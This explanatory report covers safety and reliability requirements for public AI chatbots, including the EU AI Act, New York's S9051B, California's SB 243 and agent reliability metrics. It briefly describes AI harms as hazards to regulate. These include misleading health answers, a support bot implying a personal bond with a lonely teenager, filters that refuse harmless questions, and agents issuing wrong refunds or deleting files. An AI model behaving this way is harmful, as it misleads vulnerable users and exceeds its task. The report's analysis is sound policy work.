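# Reliability and Safety Requirements for AI Systems Used by the General Public

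## What counts as a public AI system and as a specialised one

A public AI system is an AI product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that anyone can use without training or vetting. A specialised AI system is one that a company builds, tests and offers for a stated task under stated conditions, often for trained users. An example is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces safety engineering to space flight and military equipment around 1950. The field has continued to judge a product in the place where people will use it. This practice suits specialised systems well, but it is much less clear how to apply it to a product that people use everywhere, for nearly everything.

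The same language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) can be used in both public and specialised systems. For example, a 55-year-old man might ask a public chatbot whether the tightness he has felt in his chest since lunch could be indigestion, while a hospital tool uses the same model to summarise a patient's earlier scan report in two lines for the radiologist reading the new scan. Either output may leave out something important. The radiologist has the full report, both scans and years of practice in reading them, so she could notice that the summary left out a nodule. The man has only the chatbot's answer, and nobody else is there to ask about his symptoms. He may not have mentioned that the pain runs into his jaw because he did not know it mattered.

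### Requirements, and the words they use

An enforceable requirement has four parts: a property the system must have, a threshold for that property, a way of showing that the system meets the threshold, and someone who is responsible if it doesn't. For the hospital tool, one might require that the summary omit an urgent finding in no more than one report in a thousand, that two radiologists check this on five thousand reports from the hospitals that plan to use the tool, and that the manufacturer be responsible for the result. These numbers are only illustrative, and a hospital might well want stricter ones, but the requirement is specific enough for the manufacturer to start work on it immediately. "The chatbot must give safe health advice" loosely names a property but includes no threshold, test or responsible party.

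The property is usually reliability or safety, which people often conflate. Reliability is the extent to which a system does what it is meant to do, repeatedly and under varying conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Safety engineers have traditionally used "harm" to mean physical harm, mostly to people and sometimes to the environment. For a chatbot, the term must also cover harms such as savings lost because of bad legal advice or depression made worse by a long conversation. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

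A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump, a device that pushes a drug into a patient at a set speed, running at the wrong rate, though the patient may not be injured. Engineers work back from the hazard to the faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve or an operator's mistake, and then add safeguards until the risk is acceptable. The worse the possible consequences, the more rigorous the checking has to be.

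A pump can also be perfectly reliable and still unsafe. Suppose a pump always delivers exactly the rate the nurse enters, but has no upper limit. If the nurse types 100 instead of 10, the pump delivers 100, even though no part of it has failed. For a long time safety engineers tended to assume that a machine working as intended was safe. Automation, above all in cars, led them to assess the "safety of the intended function" separately. Conversely, a chatbot that writes limericks and gets the metre wrong a third of the time is unreliable but harmless.

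Much of the worry about public systems concerns failures like the pump's. The man with the tight chest may get a fluent, accurate answer to a question that left out his jaw pain. A system could fail in this way and still score highly for reliability on typed questions.

Safety also depends on where a machine is used and who is near it. McDermid and colleagues imagine one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it touches frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers have to limit the force it can apply and take great care over the control software. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. A certificate that the robot, or the language model in the opening example, "is safe" would be close to meaningless without specifying where it will be used.

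The provider and the deployer share responsibility for an AI system. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, while the deployer uses it in its own work or service. The hospital is a deployer. It decides who may log in, trains them, and can withdraw the tool if the summaries turn out badly. People using a chatbot at home have no such organisation overseeing it, so the company that runs the chatbot has to fill both roles, or nobody acts as deployer.

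### Breadth of tasks and breadth of users

The hospital tool and the chatbot differ in both scope and users. The hospital tool does one task for a few hundred professionals, while the chatbot does almost any task and is open to anyone. These differences often occur together, but they don't have to, and they cause different problems for people writing requirements.

| | Trained or vetted users | Anyone |
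|---|---|---|
| **One stated task** | Clinical tool that summarises scan reports | Robotaxi |
| **Many tasks** | General model inside a firm | Public chatbot |

A robotaxi has one task, driving people where they want to go, and it does this only within its operational design domain, the stated roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. Anyone can be a passenger. The company does not train passengers and hardly needs to, because they can do little more than name a destination and get out, and the car drives no worse if they are drunk. Pedestrians and other drivers are also exposed to the car without having agreed to it, but driving is a known activity, and its safety can be measured in collisions per million miles.

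A general model used inside a firm is the opposite case. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Staff at an insurance company that buys access to one may use it to draft letters and check spreadsheets, and nobody can list all the tasks in advance. But the firm knows who its users are. It can forbid some uses, require a second person to read anything that goes to a customer, and keep logs. Employees will sometimes break these rules, and the firm has a fair chance of finding out. Business use is a substantial part of the market. CTV News quotes a company statement that OpenAI's models reach more than two million businesses, and OpenAI has put the enterprise side at more than 40% of its revenue.

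The public chatbot has neither limit. Its provider cannot list the tasks and does not know the users.

Real products do not always stay within one category. A bank may offer a chatbot only for questions about accounts, which should put it in the same category as the robotaxi. But customers can type anything into a free-text box, which makes it hard to keep the chatbot to its stated task, regardless of the terms of service. If the chatbot runs on a general model and a customer writes that she has lost her job and sees no way out, it will give some answer, and the bank will then be party to a conversation that nobody there designed.

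The robotaxi meets both definitions, because it is open to anyone and built for a stated task. To avoid confusion, "public AI system" from here on means a general-purpose chatbot or assistant unless the context plainly shows otherwise.

### How many people use public systems

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include users of OpenAI products other than ChatGPT. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) gives a monthly count for its chatbot. It was published on 11 August, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave the same round figure with its results in late October. A year earlier, the app had 650 million monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

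These two numbers should not be added together, because many people use both products. They are also hard to compare, because someone who opens a chatbot once a month counts fully toward Google's billion but would appear in OpenAI's weekly count only about one week in four. Neither number shows how heavily people use the products. Rijo notes that Alphabet's earnings documents contain no figure for daily use. Anyone estimating how often something goes wrong would want that figure or, better still, a count of messages.

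The public also uses AI systems other than chatbots. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), an account of the company's developer conference, reports more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with Google's search results, and over a billion for AI Mode, a more conversational form of search. Both are public AI systems under the definition above. Many AI Overviews users never decided to consult an AI system. They typed a search query and received a summary with the results, so it is rather difficult to argue that they accepted whatever risk it carried.

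People do more with these products than the word "chatbot" suggests. Google reports that 63% of Gemini users now talk to the app aloud and that 38% of school requests include an attachment. The app can also act in more than 40 other apps, such as by booking a ride or reserving a table, so its mistakes may now include actions taken in the user's name as well as incorrect answers.

Gemini users do not all use the same model. According to Rijo, free accounts lost access to the Flash and Pro models on 9 October 2026 and kept only Flash-Lite. Four days later, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to consumers only on paid plans. Test results for Argon are therefore weak evidence about what a free user gets, and a requirement that refers only to "Gemini" does not specify which system it applies to.

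In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably still below 10% when Bengio and colleagues published their findings in February 2026. Google writes of building "for the next billion". If it succeeds, many of those people will live in places where the languages and health services differ from those of current users. Advice to "see your doctor today", for example, is less useful where the nearest doctor is a day away.

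### Why the public chatbot is the hardest case

Of the four cells, the public chatbot is the hardest to write requirements for, which doesn't make it the most dangerous. A robotaxi that fails can kill someone within a second, and few chatbot answers can. But the robotaxi's operator has a fair idea of what it would have to show to establish that its cars are safe enough, even though it may have great trouble doing so.

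Engineers often assemble their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable for one particular use in one specified setting. McDermid and colleagues explain that regulators are likely to base their approval on it. A public chatbot has no one particular use, and people can use it anywhere they have a phone. This also makes the standard methods of analysis hard to apply. A hazard and operability study considers how a system might deviate from its intended function and whether the deviation could contribute to a hazard, so analysts need an intended function to start from. Fault tree analysis usually starts from a known hazard and works down to the component failures that could combine to cause it, but a chatbot's bad answer about chest pain often has no failed component behind it.

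A car-industry standard allows engineers to certify a part without knowing where it will be used, under the name "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, found this difficult in practice. Their example is a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one to each front wheel and one to the rear axle, or use one or two motors to drive only the rear wheels. Even these few layouts were more complex to analyse than a single actual design would have been. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, and its users keep finding new ones.

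The four parts of a requirement are harder to fill in for the chatbot than for the hospital's tool. "Omits an urgent finding" made sense as a property because the scan report contained the findings, but a stranger who asks the chatbot an open question may never type the urgent fact. A single threshold would have to cover both requests for limericks and questions about heart attacks, and one error in a thousand is far too strict for limericks and possibly far too lax for heart attacks. For evidence, the manufacturer of the hospital's tool could draw reports from the hospitals that would use it, whereas the chatbot's provider has to guess what a billion people will ask next month, or find some way to learn it from what they asked last month. The provider is the obvious party to hold responsible, but it cannot watch over each user as a hospital can watch over its staff.

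Safety engineers also worry about common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. A flaw in a widely used AI model is similarly present in every conversation that touches on it, in every country, until the provider changes the model, whereas a careless doctor harms only that doctor's own patients.

Some of the leading companies' published safety work instead assesses the model itself, apart from any particular use. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety, in contrast to "downstream" safety, which assesses a product in its setting. They describe Google DeepMind's framework as covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the acceleration of AI research. These are serious concerns, and a model can be tested for them without knowing who the user is. But a model that passes every such test could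 still recommend an antacid to the man with the tight chest.

A more promising approach is to divide the chatbot's use into pieces, such as health questions, and write a requirement for each as if it were a specialised system. A provider can then choose a property and a threshold that fit the piece, but it cannot assume that a good result in one piece carries over to another. Bengio and colleagues call the performance of leading systems "jagged". In early 2026, these systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still struggled to count the objects in an image. Particular weaknesses will change from one model to the next, but because performance is uneven, each piece needs its own evidence, including the pieces that look easy. Dividing up the tasks also does not narrow the range of users. A requirement for health questions would still have to work for both a nurse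 who describes her symptoms precisely and a man who thinks he has indigestion.

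## Intended purpose and the limits of use

The method for writing a requirement for a chatbot's health answers comes from specialised systems, whose makers begin by writing down what the system is for. In this statement, called the intended purpose, the provider specifies the system's use and the conditions of that use. Makers derive almost everything else in a requirement from it.

### From a stated purpose to a safety case

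The maker of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms might state that it is for radiologists who read routine screening images of women aged 50 to 70, taken on four makes of X-ray machine. The statement might add that the radiologist also looks at every image herself. The maker can then list the hazards. The software may miss a cancer, and a radiologist who has come to trust it may look less carefully. It may mark healthy tissue and lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Breast implants may produce images unlike those it learned from. The maker can also leave out some hazards, such as a worried patient running the software at home, because it sells the software only to clinics.

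The same statement determines the test conditions: screening images, women of those ages, those four machines, and radiologists working at their normal pace. The meaning of a threshold also depends on it. To take some invented numbers, suppose that 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and that the software finds 90% of cancers. Among 10,000 women, 60 have cancer and the software misses 6 of them. If a clinic uses the software for women who have already found a lump, and 60 in every 1,000 of these women have cancer, the software misses 60 cancers among 10,000 women, even if it still finds 90%. A hospital that could accept the threshold for screening might well reject it for the lump clinic.

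Finally, the maker assembles the safety case, which sets out each hazard, the safeguard against it and the test results that show the safeguard works. The safety case covers screening only, so use in the lump clinic would require new tests and a new argument.

For a driverless car, the operational design domain sets out the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. A company might limit its cars to the mapped streets of one city, at up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night but never in snow. Engineers look for hazards within these conditions, such as a child running out between parked cars or a cyclist without lights. They can leave out ice on a mountain road because the car isn't meant to drive there. They then test on the city's mapped streets and set a limit on collisions per million miles.

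The car also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, a task that the mammogram software's maker mostly leaves to the clinic. If snow starts to fall, the car must detect it and stop somewhere safe, and a passenger can't make it continue. The company builds this limit into the car and has to show, as part of the safety case, that the limit holds.

### The argument from unbounded use

A sceptic can argue that proper requirements for a public chatbot are impossible. A requirement needs a list of hazards, because otherwise nobody knows what to test. Analysts find hazards by going through the conditions of use, but a public chatbot's conditions of use are unbounded, so nobody can write the list.

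The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is shakier than it looks.

Some requirements don't need a list of hazards. A regulator can limit a robotaxi's collisions per mile whatever causes them, including causes that no engineer thought of. This works because crashes are hard to miss and the company knows how far its cars have driven. There is no comparable count of harms from chatbots. If the man with the tight chest takes an antacid and has a heart attack that night, the hospital will record it, but the chatbot's provider will probably never hear of it. Duties to keep logs or investigate complaints don't need a complete list either, but they don't set a level of safety that the product has to reach. So the first premise is roughly right for requirements that set a threshold, at least where harm happens out of the provider's sight.

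The second premise is false as it stands, because analysts can also start from a harm and work backwards. The European Union did this in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It adds a ban on AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and another on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, and neither required a list of everything people do with image generators. A provider breaks a ban if generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider of a general image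 generator therefore can't avoid the bans by saying that it intended the product for other uses.

A reviewer can often recognise these harms from the image and some knowledge of who is in it and whether that person agreed. Harmful advice about indigestion is harder to recognise, because the same sentence may be right for one person and dangerous for a man whose pain runs into his jaw. Identifying harms of this kind requires knowing who is asking and in what situation, so the second premise still largely holds here.

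The third premise is true in that the provider has set no boundary on use. Whether use is unbounded in practice depends on what the provider can find out about its users and which limits it can enforce.

### Four ways to bound the use

The provider's own logs are the most obvious source of information. After a few months, a provider can count what people have asked. It can then analyse the hazards of the common uses, much as the maker of the mammogram software does. Rare uses are harder to deal with because they still involve many people. If a service has 1.2 billion weekly users and only one in 100,000 uses it for a particular purpose in a given week, that is 12,000 people.

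Logs also don't always show why someone asks a question. Someone who asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller may be a parent, a nursing student or a person thinking of suicide. Nor can logs show the hazards of features that don't exist yet. Before the Gemini app could book a ride, no log could have shown what goes wrong when it books the wrong one. The provider therefore has to keep revising any hazard list based on usage. If a company is responsible only for the uses it knows about, it also has an incentive not to look for others, which is a good reason for laws to base responsibility on what a provider could reasonably have foreseen.

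Terms of service are the easiest limit to impose and the weakest. A clause forbidding medical use does not stop anyone from typing a question about chest pain, and most people will not have read it. It mainly affects who is to blame if something goes wrong.

A provider can instead block topics, which is closer to what the driverless car does when snow begins. But a car can measure snow fairly well, while the subject of a conversation is often unclear. "What tea is good for a tight feeling after lunch?" could be a question about tea or about a medical symptom. A filter strict enough to catch the man who mistakes a serious symptom for indigestion will also turn away people with harmless questions. If the system tells him "I can't discuss health", he may ring a doctor, or he may go to bed. Someone has to test the filter for both missed cases and needless refusals, but this is at least a bounded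 task with a measurable result.

The most promising limit may be a separate mode for a subject such as health. The provider could state the mode's purpose, test it with realistic patients and have it ask follow-up questions, such as whether pain spreads to the jaw or arm. But someone who blames his pain on lunch will not select "health" from a menu, so the product would have to detect that his question is about health and switch him to that mode.

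A provider that tests only a product's health mode can underestimate how often people with health questions get bad answers, because some of those questions never reach that mode. Suppose the product sends 95% of health questions to the health mode, which gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and the rest to the ordinary chatbot, which does so 10% of the time. Then 0.95% of all health questions get a bad answer in the health mode, and another 0.5% get one outside it. The provider would report an error rate of 1%, but the rate for people with health questions would be 1.45%, with about a third of the failures coming from the 5% of questions that never reached the mode. These numbers are invented, and the gap between the two modes may be much smaller in a real product.

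Together, the four methods define a chatbot's common uses well enough for a provider to list hazards and set thresholds for them, although none sets limits as firm as those of a mammogram tool. The sceptic is still right that no such list will be complete and that the provider needs a way to find what is missing.

### Purpose and capability in the EU AI Act

The AI Act relies heavily on intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use (European Commission, *Article 3*). The intended use is the one the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales material. An advertisement can therefore count as evidence of purpose, even if the company privately intended something else.

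Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not in accordance with the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. "Misuse" is a harsh word for some of these uses, such as asking a chatbot about chest symptoms.

The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the international law firm White & Case, criticises this definition for leaving open whether the intention that counts is the provider's, the deployer's or someone else's. Article 3(12) largely answers this by naming the provider. The criticism is stronger when a customer has bought a general system and given it a new purpose, which happens often.

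European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. High-risk systems are subject to duties on testing, records and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law covers and an outside body must assess, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit.

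Intended purpose plays almost no part in the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of registered users.

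A public chatbot comes under both sets of rules. The provider of the underlying model has duties based on the model's capability, however people use it. The chatbot built around the model is a system, and only its intended purpose can make it high-risk. Annex III covers emergency triage of patients but not everyday health questions. The chatbot's answer to the man with the tight chest would come under the high-risk rules mainly if the provider intended the chatbot for diagnosis, which would make it a medical device.

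In May 2026 the European Commission proposed a reading of the Act that would classify many more chatbots as high-risk. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would have authorities treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's examples or marketing promote that use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that the presumption may be hard to overcome.

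The guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not be binding. Their interpretation closes an obvious loophole but brings back the problem of unbounded use. A provider whose chatbot could screen job applicants and assess borrowers would have to meet the requirements for both uses, even though it designed the product for neither. To avoid this, many providers would probably prefer to advertise more carefully.

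The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission's draft records the original dates, and the regulation itself sets the new ones.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on generating sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
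| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk products under Annex I, the list of EU product laws (originally 2 August 2027) |

The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption may be short for a chatbot that gets a new model every few months, depending largely on which changes the authorities count as significant.

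### Disclaiming a use that millions make

A provider can sometimes pass its duties to someone else by forbidding a use. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* discusses a case in which Microsoft bars customers from using Copilot, its AI assistant, to filter job applications, but someone at a customer's office does so anyway. Under the EU AI Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A lawyer at the firm William Fry called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". The customer could take on a provider's duties without realising it.

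The Digital Omnibus makes the disclaimer more valuable. The original provider would normally have to help the new provider with documents and technical access, but it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Passing a provider's duties to a customer who puts the system to a new use may be fair between two companies, because the customer has lawyers, chose that use and can stop it. Home use involves no such customer, and the Act places no deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal ends. If a chatbot's terms exclude medical use and a man at home asks it about chest symptoms, the duties of a high-risk provider do not pass to him, and nobody has them unless the chatbot is high-risk on other grounds.

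The concept of foreseeable misuse mostly doesn't fill this gap. Providers have to consider such misuse when they manage the risks of a system already classed as high-risk, but that classification depends first on the system's purpose. A company that consistently excluded medical use, in its advertisements as well as its terms, might therefore keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class however many people asked it about chest pain. The Commission's draft makes this harder for companies that also market their chatbots as good for everything, as most do.

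New York's legislators have been less willing to let contracts decide who is liable. The chatbot law the state passed in October 2026 voids any contract term that waives liability under the law, or that shifts that liability to someone else in exchange for access to the product. *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes a separate bill, then pending, on chatbots that give advice only a licensed professional may give. Under the bill, telling users that the chatbot is not human would not protect its owner from liability.

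Providers have a reasonable case for disclaimers. They may never have invited people to treat the product as a doctor. If popularity alone gave them all the duties of a medical-device maker, the easiest response would be to refuse health questions altogether, and many people would then get worse advice or none. This argument is good where a use is rare or users hide it, but much less convincing where the provider can count the use in its logs and earns subscriptions from it, since no one else can see those conversations or test the product against them. Such a provider should at least have to measure how often its answers are wrong, even if it does not have all of a device maker's duties. The AI Act already lets a model's number of users count towards its provider's duties, and legislators could do the same with the number of people who use a product for a particular purpose.

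### New York's S9051B

New York's law takes a different approach from the AI Act's high-risk rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, as bill S9051B, on 28 October 2026. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) applies to any "covered AI companion", meaning a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. A system can fit this description without offering companionship.

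The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. Five concern how the chatbot presents itself: presenting itself as human or alive; presenting itself as having a personal or professional relationship with the user or authority over them; presenting itself as having opinions, or making emotional appeals; flattering the user; and deceiving minors about its being a machine. Two concern the user's private life. The chatbot may not bring up the user's emotions except in direct response to a prompt, and may not use personal or health information received more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Three cover content: encouragement of self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouragement of secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help; and sexually explicit material. Another covers outputs that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety guardrails. The last lets the attorney general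 add features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

This hazard list is for products without a stated purpose, and it names behaviours that someone can look for in a transcript. A company may not provide these features to a user in New York unless it has checked the user's age by a permitted method and does not know the user to be under 18. A company that provides them without checking breaks the law even if all its users are adults. Asking users their age is not enough, because the company may rely on a user's own statement only when the user admits to being a minor. The company must offer more than one method, including at least one that does not use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

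Only the attorney general can enforce the law. An earlier version let users sue for punitive damages, which the Business Council of New York State criticized in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. The attorney general can seek restitution, the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data, and up to $25,000 per violation. The text does not define a violation, so the maximum penalty for one unsafe feature that reaches a thousand teenagers might be $25,000 or $25 million.

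The text of the New York law gives a starting date of 1 January 2027, as does Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gives the date as 1 June 2027, and notes that the governor's approval memo may change the starting date.

Bot Mutiny points out that it is also unsettled whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The definition seems to fit them easily, and supporters of the bill had them in mind. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, argues that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than AI companions, and that children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal matters are more likely to take the answers as advice from someone they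 trust. A child could therefore encounter the problem of unbounded use within one conversation.

The law exempts a chatbot that a business offers solely for customer service, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but only if the chatbot is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified ...". Systems for a business's internal use are exempt without this condition. For a product offered to the public, stating a purpose is therefore not enough, and the chatbot must actually be limited to that purpose.

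### A shop's support bot in New York and California

Suppose a furniture shop's website has a support bot that runs on a general-purpose model, with instructions to help with orders and returns. A 16-year-old asks why her bed is late and adds that she has just moved and has nobody to talk to. The bot answers kindly, asks how she has been sleeping and tells her it is always there for her.

Under New York law, the furniture shop loses the exemption for customer service bots because its bot can respond on another topic, even though the shop offers it solely for customer service. The shop loses the exemption for every customer, since the condition applies to the bot and not to one conversation. Losing it does not in itself break the law. The bot's reply to what the customer wrote about being alone may well be permissible, as a direct response to her message. Its question about her sleep is more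 doubtful, and "always there for you" comes close to claiming a personal relationship. Bringing up on Thursday what she wrote on Monday would be a further problem. The shop now has to check its customers' ages, remove all these features, or restrict the bot to furniture.

In February 2026, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) objected that the bill's open-ended wording could cover customer service chatbots. The final exemption resolves this objection only for businesses whose chatbots cannot go off topic.

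California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, defines companion chatbots by their capabilities, regardless of how the company markets them. A companion chatbot is an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The model underlying a furniture store's chatbot could probably do all of this, but the chatbot itself might not if it retains nothing about customers after the chat window closes. Whether it meets the definition may therefore depend on whether one judges the model or the product.

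But the law excludes a bot "used only for customer service" without saying whose use counts. The shop uses its bot only for that purpose, but the girl used it for company for a few minutes. The shop has the better argument, because the same law excludes bots in video games only if they cannot discuss mental health or keep up a conversation unrelated to the game. Legislators presumably meant to leave that condition out for customer service bots. So the furniture bot probably falls under New York's law but not California's.

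New York's test fits the risk better, since the girl's situation is the same whatever the shop intended. But the test is hard to meet because it sets no threshold for "unable," and a bot whose filter stops 999 of every 1,000 messages about other subjects can still respond to the remaining one. A strict reading could also discourage a shop from having its bot give a crisis line's number to a customer who writes that she wants to die, because that is a response on another topic. The attorney general can make rules under the law and could settle both points by stating how often a bot may stray before it counts as able to respond on other topics, and by allowing a fixed message that directs people to help.

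## What reliability means and how it is measured

Setting a limit on how often a furniture chatbot may go off topic requires a way to measure how consistently it behaves. AI companies mostly publish average accuracy, the share of test questions or tasks that a model gets right. This measure leaves out much of what engineers mean by reliability.

### Two assistants that succeed 80% of the time

Suppose a tester gives two assistants the same 100 tasks many times. The first assistant always completes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20, which all involve time zones. The second fails each task 20% of the time, at random. Both have an average accuracy of 80%.

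Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure called outcome consistency that separates the two. The tester runs each task several times and works out p, the share of runs that succeeded. The score is the average, over all tasks, of

(2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first assistant scores 1. The second has p = 0.8 on every task and scores 0.36. With only five runs per task, the measured p varies by chance and the second assistant would score about 0.49 on average, so short tests make erratic systems look more consistent than they are. The measure also doesn't distinguish success from failure, so an assistant that fails every task every time also scores 1.

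The difference matters most to people who rely on an assistant repeatedly. If each assistant tries every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80% of the tasks, but the second does so on only 33%. Users can learn not to ask the first assistant about time zones, and its maker can find and fix the fault, but the second assistant's failures have no pattern to learn.

Asking again often exposes random failures. If a user asks the second assistant a yes-or-no question five times and takes the majority answer, that answer is right 94% of the time. The first assistant's consistent failures are easier for a tester to find, but a user who asks again only gets the same mistake and may take the repetition as confirmation. For the man with the tight chest, a consistently wrong answer could well be more dangerous than a random error.

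### Robustness, predictability and severity

Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from engineering practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser, but most of its measures also suit a chatbot that only answers questions.

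Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions change. For example, a tool might stop responding, a database might list its fields in a new order, or a user might word the same request differently. To measure robustness, the tester divides accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy and caps the result at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests, the score is 0.75.

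Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence helps users decide when to trust it. One part of this is calibration. The tester sorts all N answers into groups by stated confidence and calculates

calibration = 1 − Σ (n / N) × |a − c|

where, for each group, n is the number of answers, a is the share that were right and c is the average confidence. An assistant that claims 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them gets a perfect 1, although its confidence is no help in spotting the failures. Now suppose the first assistant claims 95% on the tasks it can do and 30% on the time-zone tasks. Its calibration drops to 0.90, yet its warnings have become far more useful.

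Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, or whether a system gives its successes higher confidence than its failures. Their overall predictability score, based on the Brier score, rewards both qualities. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The assistant that always reports 80% confidence gets 0.84, and the one that reports lower confidence on tasks involving time zones gets 0.98.

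The fourth dimension, safety, has a narrow meaning here: how often a system breaks a rule while doing a task, and how severe the consequences are. The formula is

safety = 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm)

S_comp is the share of tasks without a violation. S_harm is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and an average would hide them. If safety made up a quarter of the score, an assistant that caused a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks would lose only 0.0025 points. They instead set a separate, hard constraint against any decline in safety, much as aviation regulators set separate limits for catastrophic failures.

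The same reasoning counts against the safety score, because the score multiplies frequency by severity. Suppose one file assistant makes a trivial, easily corrected change that nobody asked for in 200 of every 10,000 tasks, while another permanently deletes documents in 50 of every 10,000. Both score 0.995, but hardly anyone would choose the second. Requirements for public systems would be better with a separate limit for each level of severity.

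### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Removing the faulty tasks noticeably improved the models' calibration scores, because a model that answers correctly with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

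The team ran every task five times, reworded each instruction five ways, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. They asked each agent afterwards how confident it was, and had another AI model check for broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

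Most models coped well when a tool failed, but several did much worse when someone reworded the instruction, especially on the GAIA benchmark. Sensitivity to wording is the worse weakness for a public system, because the provider can repair its tools but can't control how users phrase their requests.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. On GAIA, however, the models' confidence scores got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and those of some of the newest models got worse. Such scores give users a fair idea of how often a model fails overall, but little warning that a particular answer is wrong. Recent models also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

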